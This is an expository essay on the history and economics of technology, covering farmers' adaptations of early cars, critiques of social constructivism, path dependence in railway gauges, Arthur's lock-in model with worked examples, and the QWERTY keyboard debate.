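Economists had used the term "technological trajectory" for a direction in which a technology keeps improving, apparently by its own logic. MacKenzie argued that such a trajectory persists partly because people expect it to, an argument that does not require anyone to be deceived.

Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that can help make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. If a chip maker expects its rivals to double their components within two years, it sets itself the same target, because a slower chip won't sell. Equipment suppliers design machines for that target, and software companies write programs that will need the faster chips. If they all act on the forecast, they make it much more likely to come true,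 and a company that doubts it may fall behind even if its doubts were reasonable at the time.

Expecting a technology to succeed is not enough to make it succeed. In the 1960s many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners to replace slower ones, and airlines placed orders, but only a few of the planes entered service because they were noisy and used too much fuel. A forecast may also come true for reasons unrelated to anyone's belief in it. To show that an expectation fulfilled itself, a historian needs evidence that companies would have invested differently without the forecast. Where such evidence exists, it shows that expectations can commit people to a direction before they have built anything there, which the concept of technological momentum leaves out.

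### How farmers reopened the car

By 1909 car makers had settled on a basic layout, with a large engine at the front driving the rear wheels. Kline and Pinch examine what American farm families did with cars before and after that point.

Many farmers at first tried to keep cars out of the countryside. Cars frightened horses and killed livestock, and most drivers were rich city people. In some places farmers stoned or shot at motorists. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped 13 cars. Kline and Pinch suggest that if these opponents had won, the car might have remained a short-distance city vehicle. The opposition faded as makers sold cheaper cars that could handle rutted roads, above all Ford's Model T from late 1908. By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 per cent of other households.

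Farmers had meanwhile begun using cars to power other machines. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of a farm paper to raise the rear axle off the ground and run a belt from a wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others ran hay balers, cider presses and washing machines this way. In 1915 tax assessors in Maine could not decide whether one man's car was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery. When a researcher interviewed 23 New York farm families in the 1990s, seven remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a power source, a hay rake or a pickup truck.

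In 1906, six out of seven car makers told the same farm paper that they opposed running machinery from a raised car, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gear that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. Ford was more supportive and published pictures of its cars being used to saw wood. Smaller companies began selling kits, including one for $35 that took power directly from the engine's crankshaft. Kline and Pinch count 22 companies that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor. Most of these kits appeared in 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce.

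Ford lost its enthusiasm once it had its own tractors and trucks to sell. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted cars without its approval, and in 1918 that owners who converted their cars would lose their warranties. Better tractors and trucks probably did more than these threats to end the practice, helped in the 1930s by cheap government loans for farm equipment. By the early 1950s farmers had stopped using their cars to plough fields and grind grain, and there was again closure on what a car was for.

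Kline and Pinch conclude that makers developed tractors and pickup trucks partly in response to what farmers had done. The qualification "partly" is warranted, because when a man wrote to Henry Ford in 1908 to suggest a car that could also power machinery, Ford's secretary replied that Ford was already designing a tractor for such work. Farmers had been using cars as engines for several years by then, but Ford came from a farm himself and may have had the idea independently. The case is stronger evidence that users can reopen the question of what a settled design is for, even while its basic layout stays the same.

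Users can have this kind of influence without inventing anything. Kline, writing on rural electrification, treats resistance to a new technology as a common way to negotiate what it will become. *User-made Immobilities* (Kanger and Schot, 2016) distinguishes five roles that users played in America's shift to the car: producers, legitimators, intermediaries, citizens and consumers. Farmers were producers in this sense if they built their own belt drives, and consumers if they only bought a Model T.

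### Winner's criticism

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner called the theory that society determines technology a needed corrective to naive determinism. But in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he accused the theory's followers of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He wrote that they explained why one device prevailed over others but seldom asked what it then did to communities or to people's everyday lives.

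Winner also objected to how social constructivists choose the groups they study. An analyst who looks for people with a recorded view of an artefact will miss people nobody consulted. In his 1980 essay, Winner discussed a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that suited large growers and put many farm workers out of work. A historian could describe every dispute among the engineers and growers and still overlook most of the people the machine harmed.

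Even groups that have a say may have very unequal power. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, call the approach "agency-centered" because it explains outcomes by what groups do, and they too object that it hides differences in power. For example, a company that can take away a dealer's livelihood has more bargaining power than a customer who writes to a farm paper, though both count as relevant social groups.

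In 1984, Pinch and Bijker made the wider social and political setting the last stage of their programme, but they had not yet studied it. Kline and Pinch concede that the original method included little about social structure and power. To address this, they borrow Bijker's later definition of power as the capacity to get other people to act for one's own ends. Ford's dealers agreed with farmers that a car could serve several purposes, and some made money from conversions, yet Ford could make them stop. Ford's power was limited because a dealer could leave and sell another company's cars.

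Kline and Pinch reply that a historian can expect excluded groups, such as women or African Americans, to have had little influence, and can look for them. This is sensible, but the historian must already know about the exclusion from a source other than the method.

Kline and Pinch have a better answer to Winner on consequences. He was right that most constructionists had not studied them, but their work on the car in farm life shows that a constructionist can. Farm men made nearly all the conversions of cars to other uses, and the only exception Kline and Pinch found was a woman farmer who pulled a hay rake with her car in 1918. Many farm men took pride in their skill with machines, and adapting the car reinforced the idea that such skill belonged to men. Women gained mobility, though not necessarily leisure. An Ohio man wrote in 1919 of a farm woman who left dinner in an insulated cooker,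 drove 41 miles to visit her daughter, went shopping and was home in time to serve a late supper. The car also made it easier for her to combine her butter and egg round with the housework, but she still did all of both.

### Explaining and predicting

Pinch and Bijker describe their model as "primarily heuristic", meaning that it mainly helps researchers notice what matters. An analyst who used it just before the air tyre's first race to predict whether the tyre would succeed would probably have expected failure, as the exhibition reviewer did. She would have interviewed engineers, sporting cyclists and members of the public, and learned that most of them disliked the tyre, each group for its own reasons. To forecast better, she would have had to guess that the tyre would also solve a problem it was not meant for.

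Closure is also hard to recognise at the time. A car buyer in 1909 and a cyclist in 1898 both had good reason to think the design was settled. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* uses a much later kind of bicycle to question whether designs stabilise at all. Kline and Pinch allow for later changes by treating closure as reversible. That fits the history but makes the concept harder to test, because an analyst can call a design closed while it lasts and reopened once it changes.

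The method supports some limited forecasts. While groups still disagree about what a product is for, as they do about chatbots, we can't be confident that its present form will last. A product that solves problems for two groups is more likely to succeed than one that helps only one of them, and an analyst can look for these overlaps in advance. A company will probably discourage uses of one product that compete with another it sells, as Ford did. An analyst can therefore often predict who will object to a design and what they will ask for. To predict who will get their way, she would also need to know what each group can withhold from the others and how hard it would be for them to choose something else.

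## How early events lock in a technology

Economists who study path dependence often trace a technology's dominance to events that seemed minor at the time. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, whose faults economists still dispute. Railway gauges offer better evidence, because many countries and companies chose them separately and historians can compare the results.

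### The origin of the standard gauge

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001), the economic historian Douglas Puffert traces this gauge to a small group of lines that carried coal to the River Tyne near Newcastle in the late eighteenth century, on rails 4 feet 8 inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson experimented with steam locomotives there in the 1810s. He kept the local gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, adding only half an inch to give the wheel flanges more room.

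Stephenson gave no particular thought to which gauge was best. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had "adopted" the gauge already in use in his home region, rather than "proposed" it. The engineers who competed with him for the Liverpool and Manchester contract wanted 5 feet 6 inches, because they regarded the railway as a new engineering problem. Puffert judges that the line would almost surely have had a different gauge if they had won, or if Stephenson had gained his early experience elsewhere. The company chose Stephenson for his broad abilities, so it may have settled the gauge of other railways without meaning to.

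The Liverpool and Manchester was the first railway designed only for steam locomotives, and the first to depend entirely on passengers and general goods, so engineers came from abroad to study it. Other companies built lines from it into Yorkshire and down to Birmingham and London, and used its gauge so that trains could run between the lines. Stephenson took the gauge to Belgium. In some other countries, local engineers laid track to fit the locomotives they had bought from Britain. Most railway engineers today would choose a somewhat broader gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the improvement would justify the cost of converting.

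### David's three conditions

David named three conditions that together locked the typewriter industry into one keyboard: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and "quasi-irreversibility of investment". Puffert found all three in railways.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. Railway companies almost never replace all their track and vehicles at once. A new wagon has to fit the old track, and when the track wears out, the new rails have to fit wagons that still have years of service left. The track gauge has therefore persisted, even though none of the original track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use.

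David used "economies of scale" to mean a saving that grows with the number of users, which later writers call increasing returns to adoption. Each railway that adopts a gauge makes that gauge more useful to neighbouring railways, and new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

An investment is quasi-irreversible if it is expensive to undo. The Netherlands, the German state of Baden, Russia and Spain all chose broad gauges in the late 1830s and 1840s, and all came to regret it. The Dutch were soon losing trade to Belgium, which shared a gauge with Germany, and converted in the 1850s. Baden converted in 1854–55, as it began a new wave of construction. Russia and Spain exchanged little traffic with the centre of Europe until their networks had grown large, and both still have their own gauges. These countries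 differed in other ways too, but the timing fits David's account well, because the ones that converted had reason to do so while they still had little track to change.

Interrelatedness rules out converting bit by bit, increasing returns make it unattractive to convert alone, and irreversible investment makes it expensive for everyone to convert together. As a partial solution, Spanish engineers doing routine maintenance are laying concrete sleepers that can hold rails at either gauge, so that a later conversion will cost less.

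### Sunk cost and the sunk-cost fallacy

A sunk cost is money someone has spent and cannot get back. It affects later decisions in one sensible way and one mistaken way, and people often confuse the two.

Past spending can sensibly affect a decision because the working equipment it bought can be cheaper to keep than to replace, as with an old power station that is already paid for. Puffert considers this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. The same reasoning applies to changing a railway's gauge. Suppose conversion would cost a company £100 million and save it £8 million every year from then on. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, those savings are worth £80 million today, so the company should keep its gauge. At 5 per cent they are worth £160 million, so it should convert. What it originally paid for the track makes no difference to this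 choice. Puffert reports an estimated cost of $5 billion for converting Spain's gauge. At 5 per cent, the conversion would have to save about $250 million a year to pay for itself.

People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they treat past spending as a reason to go on. Suppose a company has spent £50 million on a tunnel that needs another £30 million and will earn only £20 million. It should stop, because finishing would lose a further £10 million. Directors who finish the tunnel to avoid wasting the first £50 million will lose £60 million in all. One way to tell the two effects apart is to imagine that the company had received the asset as a gift. A sensible owner would still keep a working railway at its present gauge, but would not finish the half-built tunnel.

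A sound financial decision to keep a plant running can look the same from outside as a refusal to accept a loss. IG Farben's executives may have kept their gasoline plant at Leuna open because state orders would cover its running costs, or because they could not bear to write it off. The difference matters to anyone who wants to redirect a technology. Owners who have calculated correctly will change course when the figures change, so a cheaper method of conversion may be enough to persuade them, but owners who are defending an old decision may ignore it.

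### Arthur's model of two technologies

Puffert's railway research shows that lock-in happened, but not how likely it was or how large an early push it needed. W. Brian Arthur built a model in which both can be calculated. Economists had long known that increasing returns made markets hard to predict. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", as Arthur recounts in *Increasing Returns*, but Marshall could not say which firm that would be. Arthur treated the market as a series of choices subject to chance, an approach he set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989.

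Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose A or B on arrival and keeps it for good. Half of the adopters are of type R and naturally prefer A, and half are of type S and naturally prefer B. What an adopter gets from a technology is a starting value plus a gain for every earlier adoption of it. If nA people have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, the payoffs are:

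| | From technology A | From technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Because of the two types' natural preferences, aR is larger than bR for type R, and bS is larger than aS for type S. Under increasing returns, r and s are positive. Everyone knows the payoffs when they choose. The only thing an outside observer doesn't know is the order in which the two types will arrive.

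Puffert gives a numerical version. At the start, type R gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and type S gets the reverse, so each type gets 2 more from its preferred technology. Each adoption of a technology raises its payoff by 0.1. We also assume that an adopter who would do equally well with either technology chooses the one he naturally prefers.

The choice now depends on A's lead, d = nA − nB. An S-type chooses A only if 8 + 0.1 × nA is greater than 10 + 0.1 × nB, which means d must be greater than 20. Once A leads by 21, even people who naturally prefer B choose A. Each of them lengthens the lead, so B never gets another adopter. If B reaches a lead of 21 first, everyone chooses B from then on.

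Until then, every R-type adds one to the lead and every S-type takes one away. Since the two are equally likely to come next, the lead moves up and down like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. This is called a random walk, and the limits at 21 and −21 are called absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one never leaves.

| A's lead | R-type's gain from A over B | S-type's gain from A over B | Chance that A wins |
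|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | −0.1 | −4.1 | 0% |
| −10 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 26% |
| 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 74% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0 | 98% |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

In the last column, A's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its lead. The next step is equally likely to go up or down, so A's chance at any lead must be the average of its chances one step higher and one step lower, and only a straight line has this property. The chance is 0 at a lead of −21 and 1 at a lead of 21, so from a lead of x, A wins with probability (x + 21)/42. (An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, prints this formula the wrong way round, so that a larger lead appears to reduce A's chance.) A government or company that arranged ten adoptions of A at the start would raise A's chance from 50 per cent to 31/42, or about 74 per cent.

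Lock-in is certain in this example, but it can take a long time. After n steps, a random walk is typically about √n from its starting point, so reaching a distance of 21 takes roughly 21² steps. The exact average is 441 adopters. If the preference gap were 4 instead of 2, the barriers would be at 41 and the average would be 1,681 adopters.

Once A has locked in, the contest becomes steadily harder to reopen. At a lead of 121, an S-type gets 10.1 more from A than from B. S-types would prefer B again only if the lead fell to 20, which would take 101 adoptions of B in a row, all by people who would have done better with A. Even then, A would have a 98 per cent chance of winning.

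Chance has this much influence only because the two types are equally common. Arthur notes that the walk drifts if they are not, and the appendix gives the formula for that case. If 51 per cent of adopters are R-types, A wins about 70 per cent of the time from an even start. If 55 per cent are, it wins more than 98 per cent of the time. A modest majority can therefore largely decide the outcome, provided that lock-in comes slowly enough. If each adoption added 1 instead of 0.1, a lead of only 3 would cause lock-in, and a 55 per cent majority would win just 65 per cent of the time. Early accidents matter most where increasing returns are strong and adopters' preferences are evenly divided.

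### Constant and diminishing returns

With constant returns, adoption does not change the payoffs, so R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still wanders, with no barriers to stop it, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 100 adopters a typical lead is about 10, which gives A 55 per cent of the market if A is ahead. After 10,000 it is about 100, which gives A only 50.5 per cent. Almost any order of arrival leads to an even split in the end.

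With diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next adopter. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first. If each adoption subtracted 0.1 in the worked example, R-types would turn to B whenever A led by more than 20. The barriers would push the walk back towards the middle, and the lead could never pass 21. After 10,000 adopters, A's share could differ from a half by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

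Two technologies can also share a market because their users have different needs. Ring-frames and mules, two machines for spinning cotton, were both used up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. Mules were less efficient than ring-frames but could handle a wider range of grades.

Even increasing returns do not guarantee lock-in, since they may run out. If each technology in the worked example stopped improving after 15 adoptions, it would have gained 1.5, less than the preference gap of 2, so S-types would keep choosing B however many people used A. Anyone who claims that a technology will lock in therefore needs to show not just that it has a large market share, but that its advantages will keep growing with use until they outweigh people's different needs.

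### Four properties of lock-in

One of Arthur's four conclusions about choice under increasing returns is that the market may settle on the technology that serves its users less well in the long run, even if every adopter chooses sensibly. This can happen if the technology that starts ahead has less room to improve, because nobody has a reason to adopt the other one while it is still worse. In the worked example, neither technology is better for everybody, so the question of inefficiency does not arise. How often such inefficiency occurs in real markets is disputed.

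The outcome is also partly unpredictable. An observer who knows all the payoffs can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Arthur defines the "historical small events" that decide this as those outside the observer's knowledge, so they need not be random in themselves. In another of his examples, drivers on an island start with no rule about which side of the road to use, and a dog running into the road may help decide it. Someone who knew about all such events in advance could in principle predict the result.

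Arthur's third property is inflexibility, meaning that small taxes or subsidies stop working once a technology has locked in. At a lead of 21, a subsidy worth 0.1 would be enough to bring the next S-type back to B. After 100 more adopters, it would have to be worth 10.1. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. He also recognised that the eventual returns to a young technology are hard to judge, and mentioned the controversy over solar energy subsidies. According to Puffert, David made a similar point in 1987, that lock-in may come before anyone knows what returns the different paths would have brought.

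The fourth property is that the order of events matters. In a market of 21 R-types and 21 S-types, if all the R-types come first, A reaches a lead of 21. The S-types then adopt A too, so A ends with 42 adopters and B with none. If the S-types come first, B gets all 42. If the two types alternate, each technology gets 21. The people, their preferences and the starting point are the same in all three cases, which is why Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions.

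Whether the earliest events matter most, as economists often say they do, depends on the process. David pictured the keyboard market as an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the urn holds one red ball and one blue, drawing red raises the red share from a half to two-thirds. If it holds 50 of each, drawing red raises the share only to about 50.5 per cent, so later draws have less influence. In Arthur's example, by contrast, each adoption before lock-in changes A's chance by the same 1/42, whether it is the fifth or the five-hundredth, and adoptions after lock-in change nothing. A late adopter can therefore have as much influence as the pioneers did, provided lock-in has not yet happened.

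### What the model leaves out

Arthur kept his model simple by leaving out much of what companies and governments do. For example, nobody in the model owns A or B. An owner could sell B below cost until B caught up, and recover the money later.

In the model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adopters cannot wait, and they ignore what others will do later. Arthur found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. If people want to use the same standard as everyone else, and they expect technology A to win, they choose A before it has much of a lead. David thought a system could win merely because its buyers expected it to.

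Finally, the model assumes that no new technology arrives. Lock-in protects A against B, but not against something much better than both. In the worked example, once A has 300 adopters, it gives the next R-type 40 and the next S-type 38. A new technology that offered both types 41 from the start would win every later adopter. American streetcar companies, for example, faced little threat from other streetcars but lost their passengers to cars.

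North American railways are a good test of how much these omissions matter. Nobody owned a gauge, and early builders had little foresight, since most expected to serve only local traffic. But location mattered a great deal, because a railway company needs the same gauge as its neighbours and gains little from sharing one with a line a thousand miles away. In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, Puffert adapted Arthur's model by placing the companies on a grid and letting them respond to the lines around them. His simulations typically ended with a high degree of standardisation within regions but several gauges across the continent. The preferences of a few early companies and the order of construction heavily influenced which gauge prevailed in each region.

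In Ohio, the promoters of one early railway reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order because its whistle impressed them, then built their track to fit it. Its gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, became the standard in most of the state. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine regions with their own prevailing gauges. From an average point on the network, trains could reach only 18 per cent of the continent's track without meeting a change of gauge.

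That figure was 42 per cent by 1870 and 90 per cent by 1890, and companies achieved this in ways that are not open to the adopters in Arthur's model. Growing demand for long-distance transport, particularly of Midwestern grain, had made a common gauge more valuable. In 1866, two railways that used Stephenson's gauge offered to pay the Ontario line between them to add a third rail so that their trains could run through. Three years later, the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio and narrowed their track. As the connected network grew, other companies converted independently. In the South, the 14 main lines that still used a 5-foot gauge agreed to convert together, and the change was complete by the end of 1886.

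Payments, leases and agreements thus ended a costly division that no company could have ended alone. Railways moved to the gauge that already had the most track, although many engineers would have preferred a broader one. Promoters who tried a narrower gauge in those years did badly. From 1871 they built over 20,000 miles of narrow-gauge line, hoping to save money on construction and running costs. Much of that hope was unrealistic, and transferring goods wherever a narrow line met a standard one added further costs. They built very little more after 1883.

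## Whether lock-in leaves societies with inferior technology

North American railway companies used payments, leases and agreements to get rid of their incompatible gauges. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people usually find similar ways to switch when a better technology is worth the cost. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that past decisions constrain present ones, since every economy inherits equipment, skills and laws. But they doubt that markets keep people on a worse path when somebody knows of a better one and could profit by leading them to it.

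### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis classify cases of path dependence by whether the outcome is worse than some alternative, and whether anyone could have known this and acted on it. In first-degree path dependence, an early action has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a man who parts his hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, and discover later that another path would have been better. In third-degree path dependence, a better path is known and feasible, either at the time of the choice or later, and people still don't take it.

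They illustrate this with imaginary histories of two formats for home video recorders, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. VHS wins in each.

| Degree | Supposed facts | Could buyers have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| First | The formats were equally good | No |
| Second | Betamax later proved better, but nobody could have known | Only with hindsight |
| Third | Most buyers preferred Betamax, but each was unaware that the others did | Yes, by finding out and acting together |

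Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure. This category is narrow because "feasible" takes into account the cost of organising the change. Suppose a switch would benefit users by a total of £10 million but cost £15 million to organise. Liebowitz and Margolis would say the users are right not to switch. Anyone claiming a market failure has to show that someone, such as a government, could organise the switch for less than £10 million.

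### How an owner can profit from a better path

Arthur's argument that a market can settle on the worse technology uses a second payoff table, in which all adopters are alike. Technology A gives the first ten adopters 10 each, the next ten 11, and so on up to 19 for the last ten of a hundred. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten adopters, up to 31. The first adopter takes A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better for those who follow, so nobody tries B. The hundred adopters get 1,450 in total, whereas B would have given them 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, but the figures in the table add up to 1,750.) B gives the larger total only with more than 70 adopters.

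Suppose, however, that a company holds a patent on B, and that the payoffs are what a buyer gains, in pounds, when he pays exactly what the product costs to make. A buyer who refuses B can always become the first user of A and gain £10. The company therefore has to set its price so that B also leaves him with £10, or a few pence more.

| Buyers | Gain from B at cost | Most the owner can charge above cost | Owner's running total |
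|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | £4 | −£6 | −£60 |
| 11–20 | £7 | −£3 | −£90 |
| 21–30 | £10 | £0 | −£90 |
| 31–40 | £13 | £3 | −£60 |
| 41–50 | £16 | £6 | £0 |
| 51–60 | £19 | £9 | £90 |
| 61–70 | £22 | £12 | £210 |
| 71–80 | £25 | £15 | £360 |
| 81–90 | £28 | £18 | £540 |
| 91–100 | £31 | £21 | £750 |

The owner of B sells below cost to the first twenty buyers, breaks even with the fiftieth and ends up £750 ahead. If another company owned A and fought back, it could afford to give away at most £1,450, while B's owner could afford £1,750. Liebowitz and Margolis compare B's owner to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district and recovers the money from later arrivals.

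This is a strong reply to Arthur's table, but it holds only if the owner knows how good B will be before anyone has used it much and can finance the early losses. She would also never start if she expected only 40 buyers.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that buyers with full information can settle on the better technology without an owner to promote it. In their example, everyone's payoff from a shared standard depends on how many people eventually use it. If a hundred buyers all know the payoffs in the table, they can all choose B, and none would gain by switching alone. But they could also all choose A, because a buyer who expects the other 99 to choose A would get only 4 from B. Buyers therefore need to know what the others will do as well as the payoffs, and it often takes an owner's advertising and low prices to convince them that the rest will choose B.

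The contest between Betamax and VHS shows how a technology's owners can influence which format wins. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with one-hour tapes and had the American market almost to itself for two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, advertising four hours of recording time and a price of $1,000. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to VHS's longer playing time, since the formats were otherwise very similar. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. The two explanations are compatible. Longer tapes and more partners put VHS ahead, and increasing returns then drove Betamax out of the market, though it was still a good product.

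### The case against QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard became the standard example of bad lock-in because it seemed to be a third-degree case. A faster keyboard apparently existed, the US Navy had measured its advantages, and hardly anyone used it.

In David's account, QWERTY beat its early rivals largely because typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger "touch" typing on it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and beginners learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was faster, less tiring and easier to learn. By then, typists and employers were committed to QWERTY. David repeated a claim that an employer who retrained typists on the Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost within ten days.

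Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the evidence for this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The ten-day claim came from a 1944 Navy trial, and they had great trouble finding the report. A copy eventually turned up at an organisation called Dvorak International, as they recount in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the trial, fourteen Navy typists retrained on Dvorak machines for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent.

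The trial's report compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Learners improve quickly at the start, so averaging raised the QWERTY typists' measured starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this alone cut their measured gain by almost half. Correcting for it would raise that gain to something over 50 per cent, still below the Dvorak typists' gain. The report also does not explain how the Navy selected either group, so the groups may not have been comparable. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and, according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran the trial himself.

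Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, which manages supplies for the US government, and published it in 1956. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to keep QWERTY. The sample of twenty typists was small, and retraining experienced typists differs from teaching beginners, but employers had to decide whether to retrain experienced typists.

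Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert reports that Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, thinks QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. Both estimates are far below what the Navy trial suggested.

### Why the layout suited its machine

The economist Neil Kay showed in 2013 that QWERTY was well engineered. On the typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes and James Densmore developed in the early 1870s, metal bars carrying the letters hung in a circular basket under the paper. Neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist struck them one after the other, so Sholes put letters that rarely occur together in English on neighbouring bars.

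Kay tested how often neighbouring bars would have had to strike in succession to type Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times if the same machine had used Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was clearly the better choice for a typist of the 1870s.

Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that the two inventors kept the principle behind the layout as a trade secret. The inventors' 1878 patent includes a drawing of the keyboard but does not claim the arrangement. Their surviving letters also hardly discuss it, which Galbraith and Kay take as evidence of secrecy. But people also write little about things they consider minor, and the layout was one of many problems the inventors were trying to fix.

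Whatever the inventors intended, the engineering explains QWERTY's origin but not its survival. Typewriters that let typists see the print as it appeared came onto the market in the 1890s, and the old basket design gradually went out of production. The new machines could jam too, but Sholes's spacing of the bars mattered much less on them. Galbraith and Kay suggest that QWERTY survived because it makes typists alternate hands, which is faster than using the same hand twice. They checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common three-letter groups, which is thin support for so broad a claim. They also point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software, but hardly anyone does. However, learning a new layout still takes weeks and is less useful to people who also have to use other people's keyboards.

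### The claim nobody answered

Liebowitz and Margolis spent much of their effort on a popular story that David had not told. In this story, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use it in a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. They searched *The New York Times* and found many other contests, including several where rival machines succeeded. In 1889 George McBride typed 129 words a minute blindfolded on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

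David had made the narrower claim that the contest helped prove touch typing worked, at a time when independent teachers offered it only for QWERTY. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed this point about instruction. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, and noted that manufacturers still ran placement services for typists in 1923. But they gave no evidence that manufacturers offered training while QWERTY was becoming dominant. McBride's performance shows that a person could learn to touch-type on another keyboard, but a beginner in 1889 needed a school that taught it.

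David may therefore be right about how QWERTY won, but he was wrong to rely on the Navy's figures. Without them, the keyboard is poor evidence that markets leave people with much worse technology, though it better supports the weaker claim that a design can outlast the machine it was made for.

### Replies to the critics

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David complained that his critics had mistaken an illustration for the whole theory. Path dependence concerns which of several stable outcomes a process reaches, and those outcomes may be equally efficient. He also rejected the demand that he prove QWERTY inefficient. The theorems showing that competitive markets reach efficient outcomes do not hold under increasing returns, so in his view anyone who thinks such a market reached an efficient outcome ought to prove it.

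The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists did not switch if a better keyboard existed. David called this reasoning circular, because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. He has a point, since new recruits would still arrive trained on QWERTY and retrained typists might take their skill to another employer. One company could therefore lose by a switch that would benefit typists and employers as a whole. But even if markets are not guaranteed to correct such failures, a historian who calls a technology inferior still has to show that it is.

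David's best argument is that people keep patching a flawed technology, and a comparison made today misses what those patches cost. His example was the millennium bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits. He put the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion, and thought it so high partly because companies had good reason to delay, since repairing old software looked cheaper at each stage than starting again. Each of those decisions may have been correct, but together they were expensive.

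Puffert replies that people may lack foresight. If everybody in Arthur's second table, including the owner of B, wrongly expects A to stay ahead, nobody will spend £90 to get B started. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and deny that it is inefficient in any meaningful sense. That is fair if the aim is to judge how well the market used the information it had. But the adopters still end up with 300 less than they could have had, so a society that cares about the result has reason to look for information before the market settles on a technology.

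The boundary between the second and third degrees is less firm than it looks. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is. Private adopters have little reason to experiment for other people's benefit, so a planner could do better by testing both technologies for longer. Liebowitz and Margolis classify this case as third-degree because it could in principle be remedied. So ignorance can also count as a market failure if someone could have cured it at a reasonable cost.

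Puffert adds that the three degrees leave out who gains and who loses. If VHS and Betamax had been equally good, the outcome would have been efficient whichever won, but the result would still have mattered a great deal to Sony, which made Betamax.

### Experiments with rival products

We can't tell from history how good a rejected technology would have become, but in a laboratory, researchers can make one option better and see whether people get stuck on the other. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had people choose between two platforms. In some markets, the worse platform began with a monopoly that lasted a third of the market's life. In all 60 markets, the participants ended up together on one platform, and it was never the worse one. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), took this to mean that people don't get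 stuck.

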